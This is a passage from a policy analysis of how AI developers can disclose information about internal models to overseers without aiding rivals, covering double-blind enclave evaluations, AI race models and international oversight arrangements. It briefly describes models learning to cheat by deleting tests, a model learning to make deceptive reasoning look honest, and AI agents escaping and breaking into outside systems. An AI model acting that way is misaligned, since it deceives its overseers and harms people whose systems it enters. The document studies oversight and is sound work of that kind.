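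Information about how a developer uses AI in its research can also help competitors build stronger models. Bostrom points out that a competitor can imitate a firm's processes and organisation as well as its ideas. If a developer explains which research tasks it gives to AI agents, and in what order people check the results, other companies can reorganise their own research in the same way.

If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

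1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. Broadly, how do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
3. What safety mitigations apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

One proposal is for a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that is sooner. An overseer would learn from honest answers whether a model is dangerous and whether anyone is watching it, but very little about how to build one. The answers would not explain why the model became dangerous.

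The answers also have to be honest. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders struggle to verify such reports and that a developer could understate its risks. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic for a company that expects nobody to check. As a precedent for checking, Charnock and colleagues point to the first assessment of internal deployment to cover several companies, which METR published in May 2026. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use their strongest in-house models for it.

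### Where the warning and the recipe overlap

Reward design is probably the hardest case. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the tasks and the rule that scores them. If the rule gives full marks to a program that passes its tests by deleting them, the model learns to cheat. An overseer has to examine the tasks and the scoring to find out why a model cheats, but a rival could use the same material to train its own model.

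Apollo Research wants outside reviewers to see this material, and has suggested ways to begin with less. According to MINT Lab, a pilot could cover only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that differ on a worrying measure, or an outdated training run. The reviewer could also write grading instructions for the developer to apply to its own records. The returned scores would show how often the model cheated without the reviewer having to read the tasks. Because the developer could return false scores, the reviewer would need to re-grade a random sample on the developer's premises.

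Apollo also wants to know how the developer reacted to warning signs, which reveals much less about how to build stronger models. Suppose staff see a model reasoning about how to deceive them and respond by training it on examples whose reasoning looks more honest. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to make its reasoning look honest rather than to stop deceiving. An overseer could count these corrections and read why staff made each one without seeing any of the training examples.

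The second overlap is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, better tools or extra training. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them if the tester did this poorly. Charnock and colleagues point out in their earlier paper on evaluators' access that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, can greatly change results for the same model. An overseer therefore needs to know how good the scaffolding was, but a competitor could use the same scaffolding with its own model.

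The paper's main remedy is to show evaluators the scaffolding only at the highest level of access, on servers they can use for a limited, agreed period. A developer can also give a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was useful to METR and did not reveal how OpenAI had run its tests, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. An evaluator can get firmer evidence by building its own scaffolding. If its score is higher than the developer's, the developer has underestimated the model. A lower score shows very little, since the evaluator may have had less time.

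Compute allocation matters because a model can do much more when a developer uses more computing to run it, so training figures alone can understate its abilities. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting an average for the month before publication. Rivals could learn from exact figures, well before any release, that a big training run has begun, so the developer could publish a normalised figure instead. Suppose internal models take 20% of this computing in January and 35% in June. The developer sets January at 100 and reports 175 for June. Rivals learn how fast the share is growing but not how large it is.

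If a company publishes only an index, starting at 100, of the share of its work done by its models, the public can't tell how large that share is. The index would reach 175 if the share rose from 2% to 3.5%, but also if it rose from 40% to 70%. A regulator should therefore get the percentages. An overseer looking for an insider power grab needs more, because neither the index nor the percentages show who is giving the models their instructions.

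Test questions about weapons pose a different problem, because a leak could help someone build a weapon rather than a stronger model. A good question about making a pathogen has to be specific, and a complete answer would be a data hazard. Even a list of the topics testers consider most dangerous creates an attention hazard, because an attacker could use it to decide where to look. Charnock and colleagues note that transcripts of a developer's tests may also reveal its scaffolding and weaknesses in its safeguards. They would redact whatever isn't central to the results and send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

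Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a developer sees may end up in its training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that, by its account, found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models.

### Ways to reveal less

Summaries and normalised figures are the easiest way to hide how a model was built, but the developer writes them. A developer can also delay disclosure only to the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer first tell auditors and regulators whether an internal model is a variant of a public one, and tell everyone else a little later.

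On-site inspection can't stop reviewers from remembering what they read, so it is most useful for material that is valuable only in bulk. A rival would gain little from one page of a model's raw reasoning but might gain a lot from millions of pages. According to MINT Lab, Apollo would keep such records on developer-controlled machines that limit how much data can leave.

A computer can also analyze secret data and give the overseer only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several techniques for this. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Differential privacy adds small random errors to results to limit what they reveal about any single record.

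OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, another AI research group. EleutherAI hosted a private training dataset, and the two groups used OpenMined's software to show that outsiders could run their own safety checks on it without seeing confidential contents. An overseer might use a similar system to count how many documents discuss a particular pathogen without learning anything about the rest of the training data. The developer would still have to limit the number of questions, because thousands of narrow answers could together reveal most of the data's composition.

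Counting doesn't help with questions such as whether engineers ignored a warning. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests using an open language model to make repeated checks on a company's internal practices for an outside auditor. The model would run inside a secure enclave, like the one AVERI used to test Google's model, and the auditor would receive its conclusion instead of the company's files. But language models misread records, as METR and Redwood found when they used one to study the Hugging Face attack, and the auditor couldn't open the files to catch the mistake. This method is better suited to routine checks than to an investigation.

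### How Google answered questions it could not see

The pilot by AVERI and Google used an enclave to protect both sides' secrets. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve set kept by MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

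An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the data centre can't read it. It can also sign a fingerprint of the software running inside, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped in another program. This protects one customer from a data centre, but a two-sided test also has to protect the two customers from each other. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps:

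1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. AVERI prepares its questions and the code that will process the answers.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can supply a dummy version of its secret for the other to work with.
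5. Each side uploads its secret and its code. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A software tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they chose beforehand.

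The sixth step solves the main difficulty. Any program consists of small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are not secret by themselves. AVERI can therefore accept code it cannot fully read if it knows the hidden parts contain only harmless operations.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. According to MINT Lab, nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

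The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, a clear advance on a 2024 trial by UK AISI and Anthropic. The earlier trial used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and put five questions to GPT-2, a model from 2019. But the pilot fell short of the full design. Google's model relied on some proprietary code that the engineers couldn't replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint.

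Google's other roles weaken the guarantee further. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against a user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. A rival's data centre would be a better place for a test whose result could block a release.

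Running the enclave took less than 5% extra computing, according to figures from the chip maker, Nvidia. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. However, the model was the fastest and cheapest in its family and fitted on a single chip. The largest frontier models would need many chips working together under the same protection.

The method suits test questions about weapons very well. It could also help with elicitation, because it would let an evaluator hide its scaffolding from the developer. AVERI did not learn from it how Google had trained the model. A similar enclave could in principle hold training data and scoring rules while an overseer's program searched them for rewards that encourage cheating. The overseer would first have to know what to look for, and would need proof that the developer had loaded the real records.

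### How long a method stays secret

How much this protection is worth depends on how soon rivals would have found the method anyway. Bostrom suggested that a country might be unable to keep weapons secret once they were more than about one generation ahead of an enemy's, and that secrets might leak faster as the gap widened. AI developers' leads are also short. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

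These estimates measure how soon others match a result, not how soon a method spreads. A competitor may copy the method, find another one or train on the leading model's answers. The estimates still give a rough idea of how long a typical secret gives a company an advantage.

For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not publish its training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Others therefore knew the result was possible and roughly how OpenAI had achieved it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's full o1 model on several mathematics and coding tests.

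DeepSeek also published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model. Less than a week later, researchers at Berkeley reported that they had used the published method to reproduce the central effect in a tiny model that solved number puzzles, for about $30 of computing. Going from a rough idea to a working frontier model had taken months.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning technique early in 2024, before o1 existed, so it was the kind of well-prepared developer that Bostrom thought might need only a general idea. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. An overseer's confidential report would have added nothing to either route.

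An overseer who sees training details only after competitors have probably caught up would wait roughly three to seven months, according to Epoch's estimates. That is too long when a model is already misbehaving. In that case, a few reviewers would have to read the scoring rules at the developer's offices while the rules were still valuable to competitors.

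## Whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous

A report can tell competitors how strong a model is even if it reveals nothing about training methods. A competitor that learns it is behind may rush and skip safety work, which is partly why Kokotajlo once opposed openness. Researchers have modeled the problem mathematically, and their answers depend on how easily a small lead turns into victory and on whether rivals can react to one another.

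### A race in which ignorance is safest

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Five quantities describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
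- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team scores c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and µ is 2.

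If nobody knows any capabilities, even their own, each team has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), which is 1 here, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

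If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 here. A weak team takes more risks because it would rarely win otherwise and so has less to lose. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker team drops all its precautions. The leader can then choose only as much safety as its lead allows, up to the maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%.

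That average covers very different races. If the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the risk is 25% when each team knows only its own and 70% when both are public. If they are 1.8 and 0.6, the risk is 10% when they are private and zero when they are public, because the leader is so far ahead that it can take full precautions and still win. The formulas give these average risks for other races:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
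|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information raises the danger, but in the third row, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, public information is safer than private. The race is far more dangerous with five teams, and making capabilities public then adds almost nothing to the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

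In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is whether to keep what they learn private or make it public.

### How far a small lead settles the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They studied two states racing to build a dangerous technology, and gave the first state's chance of winning as:

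P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

In the model, k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in k determines who wins. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10.

Public information about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Decisiveness (m), which is how much the outcome depends on capability rather than luck, determines which effect is larger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is more dangerous with private information when m is below 6 and with public information when m is above 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less. States that know they are level then quickly become more careful,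 while a state that only suspects it is behind keeps taking risks for longer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest and credible account of Soviet strength might have prevented this race. In the satellite race, however, learning about a rival's progress made the United States move faster. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

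These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common, because the researchers picked them to fit the theory. The missile case also suggests that a rival's unverified boast may be more dangerous than silence or honest disclosure.

Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American and British officials could see that more effort would bring a bomb sooner. Secrecy and spending increased, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety received less attention. They conclude that public information is better early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and private information is safer in the final stages.

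It is hard to tell which stage frontier AI has reached. Competitors have usually caught up with the leader within months, which suggests that a small lead gives little lasting advantage. But if a company's models speed up its own research, as Stix and colleagues expect, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Publishing capabilities would then become riskier just when overseers most needed to know them.

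Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's choices affect safety too, each side has less reason to take precautions, because it bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. Weaker states can become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but the first effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. A race in which losers can also do harm seems closer to the situation in AI, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

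In a forum post about their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results and still invest in safety, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much those companies would have invested in safety if they had published less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

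### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

Both race models have each team choose its safety level once. Real companies can watch and respond to one another, so they have a reason to want information about competitors. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange.

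*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed. A safety threshold, meaning how advanced an AI the world can handle, rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that both firms keep level with the threshold.

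When the risk of disaster is low, neither firm will pace, however well it can observe the other. When the risk is high, pacing can last even if each firm hides its newest models for a long time. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if each firm soon learns when the other has stopped pacing. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed and firms keep new models hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. A shorter delay reduces this lead and therefore the incentive to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay.

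The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so a risk that seems low to them could be intolerable to everyone else. In that case, transparency alone would not slow them down.

Better information can also make a race more dangerous in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms that can never restart once they stop and can't be sure their rival is rational. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so agreement to stop early can collapse. Early stopping becomes possible again if detection is faster still.

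The race models mostly concern a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh's models. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how strong their rivals are, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models learn whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace. A company could confirm that it is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its test scores.

### When only an overseer knows

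In all these models the danger comes from what competitors do with the information. An overseer that isn't in the race and keeps the information confidential doesn't add to what competitors know. Informing such a regulator is therefore much closer to the private condition than to the public one, even if the regulator knows every company's results.

A leak can change that. In the table's first race, between two teams, the risk of disaster is 33% if capabilities stay private and 42% if they become public. If three overseers each have the invented 3% yearly leak risk used earlier, the chance of a leak within a year is about 9%. Assuming a leak reveals both teams' capabilities before they choose their safety levels, informing the overseers raises the risk of disaster by about 0.7 percentage points. Informing them is worthwhile if their oversight lowers the risk by even slightly more than that.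 The figures are illustrative, but in these models, when the leak risk is small, the racing argument against confidential reports is much weaker than the one against publication.

Official actions can also reveal information. If the NSA classed an unreleased model as a covered frontier model and the news got out, competitors would learn that the model was strong at hacking before its developer announced anything. Charnock and colleagues worry that exact compute figures could prompt rivals to speed up, and the same worry applies if a regulator quotes those figures in public.

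A regulator might try to calm the race by announcing when one company is far ahead and saying nothing when two are close. Competitors would soon realise that silence meant a close race, which is when the models predict the most corner-cutting. To prevent this, the regulator could publish the same limited types of information on a fixed schedule, whatever it finds.

Strict secrecy also has a drawback. If a regulator knows that a company is racing but can neither stop it nor tell anyone, the company's rivals can't respond, and Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency no longer works. An overseer could instead tell all the companies the answer to one agreed question, such as whether each has stayed below a set amount of training compute. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle do this for both. The companies would first have to agree on the question and relax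 some of the rules that keep METR's teams apart.

### Whether capability news speeds companies up

Companies and governments may take a danger seriously only once they know about it, and the race models leave out this benefit of publishing capabilities. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to set up the evaluation team that became METR, makes this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). He thinks developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, since they might, for example, wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. He believes realistic improvements in understanding could cut the overall risk by tens of percent.

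Christiano accepts that information about model capabilities may attract investment and speed up progress, but his "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times larger than this harm. One reason is that the people building models already know what they can do, so published tests mostly inform outsiders. Another is that progress depends on chips, money and trained staff, which a test report doesn't supply.

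Christiano also thinks that slower progress later partly offsets a speedup now, because the speedup uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later. For improvements to AI agents, he roughly estimates that gaining a day now slows progress by half a day later. He values a day later about twice as much as a day now, because researchers and governments will do more useful work once AI is visibly dangerous, so the loss and the gain cancel out. Some people argue that early progress builds momentum instead, in which case the later slowdown would not happen. Christiano doubts this but says he has not seen the case for it laid out.

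Christiano was writing about existing models that people outside the developer could study. His point about who learns most is weaker for a model that only its developer's staff have used, because rival developers may know as little about it as the public does. The point still supports telling overseers about such a model, since they are among the outsiders with the most to learn.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both people alive today and future generations. But he thinks openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' view that public capability information becomes more dangerous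 late in a race.

A laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave as the race models predict. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which apparently uses the same rules, two players each take a safe or an unsafe step every round. An unsafe step moves a player 1.5 places forward instead of one and pays more immediately, but it raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback at the end. *Falling Behind* found that a player's position in the race affected how safely they played, and that players took fewer unsafe steps when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%. The players had no investors or regulators to answer to, so the result is weak evidence of how much a company would speed up after a competitor's announcement.

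Evidence from real companies is also weak. DeepSeek responded quickly to o1-preview, but this proves little because it had already begun its work on reinforcement learning. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, soon expressed support. They were responding to a proposal rather than to news of a rival's capabilities, and expressing support doesn't require a company to slow down.

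METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier offers a better test. Researchers could compare competitors' spending, training runs and safety testing before and after the report, though they would struggle to separate its effect from those of new chips, new funding and existing plans.

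## Sharing with several national governments

Governments, like companies, compete over AI, so informing a second government raises issues that informing an auditor doesn't. The main benefit is a check the host government cannot control. If American officials keep quiet about a dangerous model because the military relies on it, a British or European official who has seen the same evidence can object.

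Foreign governments also have their own systems to protect. Australia, for example, said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Warning a government of a break-in requires sharing much less information than letting it evaluate the model.

But each foreign agency also adds to the risk of leaks, and its officials may favour their own country's companies. Britain has no major AI developer, so its testers have little commercial reason to misuse what they learn. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and either company could use what its country's officials learned from an American developer's training records. The host government can also favour friendly countries by letting them test a model before others.

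### What other governments receive

UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. That access came into doubt in September 2026, when the White House asked for American testers to go first. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

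The European Commission relies on law to get information from developers. Its AI Office receives model reports from developers that signed the Code of Practice, and in August it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests asked developers of highly capable models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Commission is formally questioning developers from both the US and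 China.

The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

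It is less clear how far a developer can refuse to answer. Mondaq distinguishes simple requests about AI systems, which companies need not answer, from requests the Commission makes by formal decision. Even a voluntary answer can bring a fine if it is misleading. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle the matter. The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, so a company might have argued that it could ignore them.

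Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Even if courts accept this reading, it would let the Commission ask about a model in internal testing only after the model had escaped.

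Governments can also share what they learn with each other. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on October 13, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They also plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, but promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership places no obligations on developers. Canada will learn of a British finding only if Britain decides to share it, and probably only if Britain's agreement with the developer allows that.

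On November 9 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies and four civil society groups also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, better information sharing and early warning. The companies will also allow some independent testing and shut their systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit.

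Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries were not listed as signatories. The call therefore has the signatures of two of the leading American developers but not of the government with the most power over them.

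The US and China held an AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At a summit later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a threshold for notifying each other. The US had no such federal reporting requirement at the time. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff the channel on each side.

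The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described covers military conduct and gives neither government any information about the other's developers.

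| Arrangement | What governments receive | Duty on the developer | State in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements | Models to test before release | None; voluntary | Testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The Indian Express |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model reports and answers to requests; the Commission can also evaluate a model | Binding and backed by fines; the Act's reach over testing is in dispute | Commission planning proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic | Mondaq; Bloomberg |
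| UK–Canada partnership | Each other's sensitive reports and evaluation methods | None | Renewed in October; joint evaluations only a possibility | Cabinet Office |
| Paris call | Known risks, early warnings and some test results | Voluntary promise without penalties | Open to new signatories | BetaKit; Libnanews |
| US–China dialogue | Notice of AI incidents, once the channel works | None | Threshold for an incident not public | VOA; The Straits Times |

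Of these arrangements, only the EU's gives a foreign government the power to compel a developer. That power depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. A model that stays in its home country, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did in September, may never fall under the EU's rules, however dangerous it is.

### Why states rarely let rivals check on them

Political scientists have studied a similar problem with weapons. Rivals would often both save money by agreeing to build fewer arms, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the monitoring that such agreements need. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to confirm that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack.

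Under their condition, an agreement is possible only if the least transparency that would convince the inspecting state (a) is no greater than the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself (s). If a is greater than s, any level of monitoring will either fail to convince the inspecting state or endanger the inspected one.

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to prove to UN inspectors that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors who could search anywhere would also learn how the regime protected itself, and the US openly wanted that regime gone. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. So Iraq had good reason to hide things even after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons.

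States agree to limits more easily when they can be watched without becoming vulnerable. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, partly because satellites could count missile silos. Each side also had missiles on submarines that satellites couldn't find, so it could still strike back after an attack on its silos.

Suppose an American developer's agents break into a hospital's computers abroad during a test, and the US government wants to prove that nobody ordered the attack. If the hospital is in Manchester, British officials would be unlikely to suspect the US government of attacking it. They would probably accept the agents' instructions and the relevant part of the activity logs as proof, especially if UK AISI could repeat the test on the same model, so a is low. The US can also show Britain a lot, because the two countries already exchange intelligence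 about hacking, so s is high and the condition holds easily.

Allies can raise s further by promising to protect what they receive. In November, the UK, Japan, Australia and several other countries joined the US in signing the San Francisco Declaration, in which they agreed to safeguard sensitive AI technology against theft, The National reports. The declaration does not require anyone to disclose anything, but an American official deciding whether to show Britain a file would have more confidence in it with such a commitment, provided Britain keeps it.

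If the hospital is in Shanghai, the US faces a much harder task. Chinese officials might well suspect an attack, and they would give little weight to an extract the Americans had chosen. They would want complete logs, proof that nobody had edited them, and perhaps interviews with the engineers. But complete logs would show which software flaws the model can exploit and how, so the US would refuse to share enough to convince China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that after an incident like this, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way.

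A smaller disclosure could still help the Shanghai hospital. The US could send the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agents used, the passwords they stole and instructions for shutting them out. Chinese staff could check each item against their own records without trusting the sender. The disclosure would also be some evidence, though not proof, that the break-in was an accident, because a government that had meant to get into the hospital would have little reason to help remove its own agents unless it was giving up one operation to protect another. Warnings about incidents avoid much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe because the recipient can check them itself.

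An agreement to slow AI development would be a harder case than either hospital. To be sure that no American company was secretly training a larger model, China would have to know about every large data centre in the US, including those that run classified military work. The US would need to know the same about China's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

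The comparison with weapons also overlooks that many AI secrets belong to companies. A government may be willing to show an ally a training record that the developer would refuse to hand over, for fear that it will reach a competitor. For an AI disclosure, s is the lower of the government's and the company's limits, unless the government can overrule the company.

### How nuclear inspectors keep secrets

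States sometimes hold evidence that another state is breaking the rules but stay silent, because publishing it would reveal how they got it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can help by examining such evidence and acting on it without sharing it. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to subjects such as war crimes and trade disputes, where the secrets may belong to companies.

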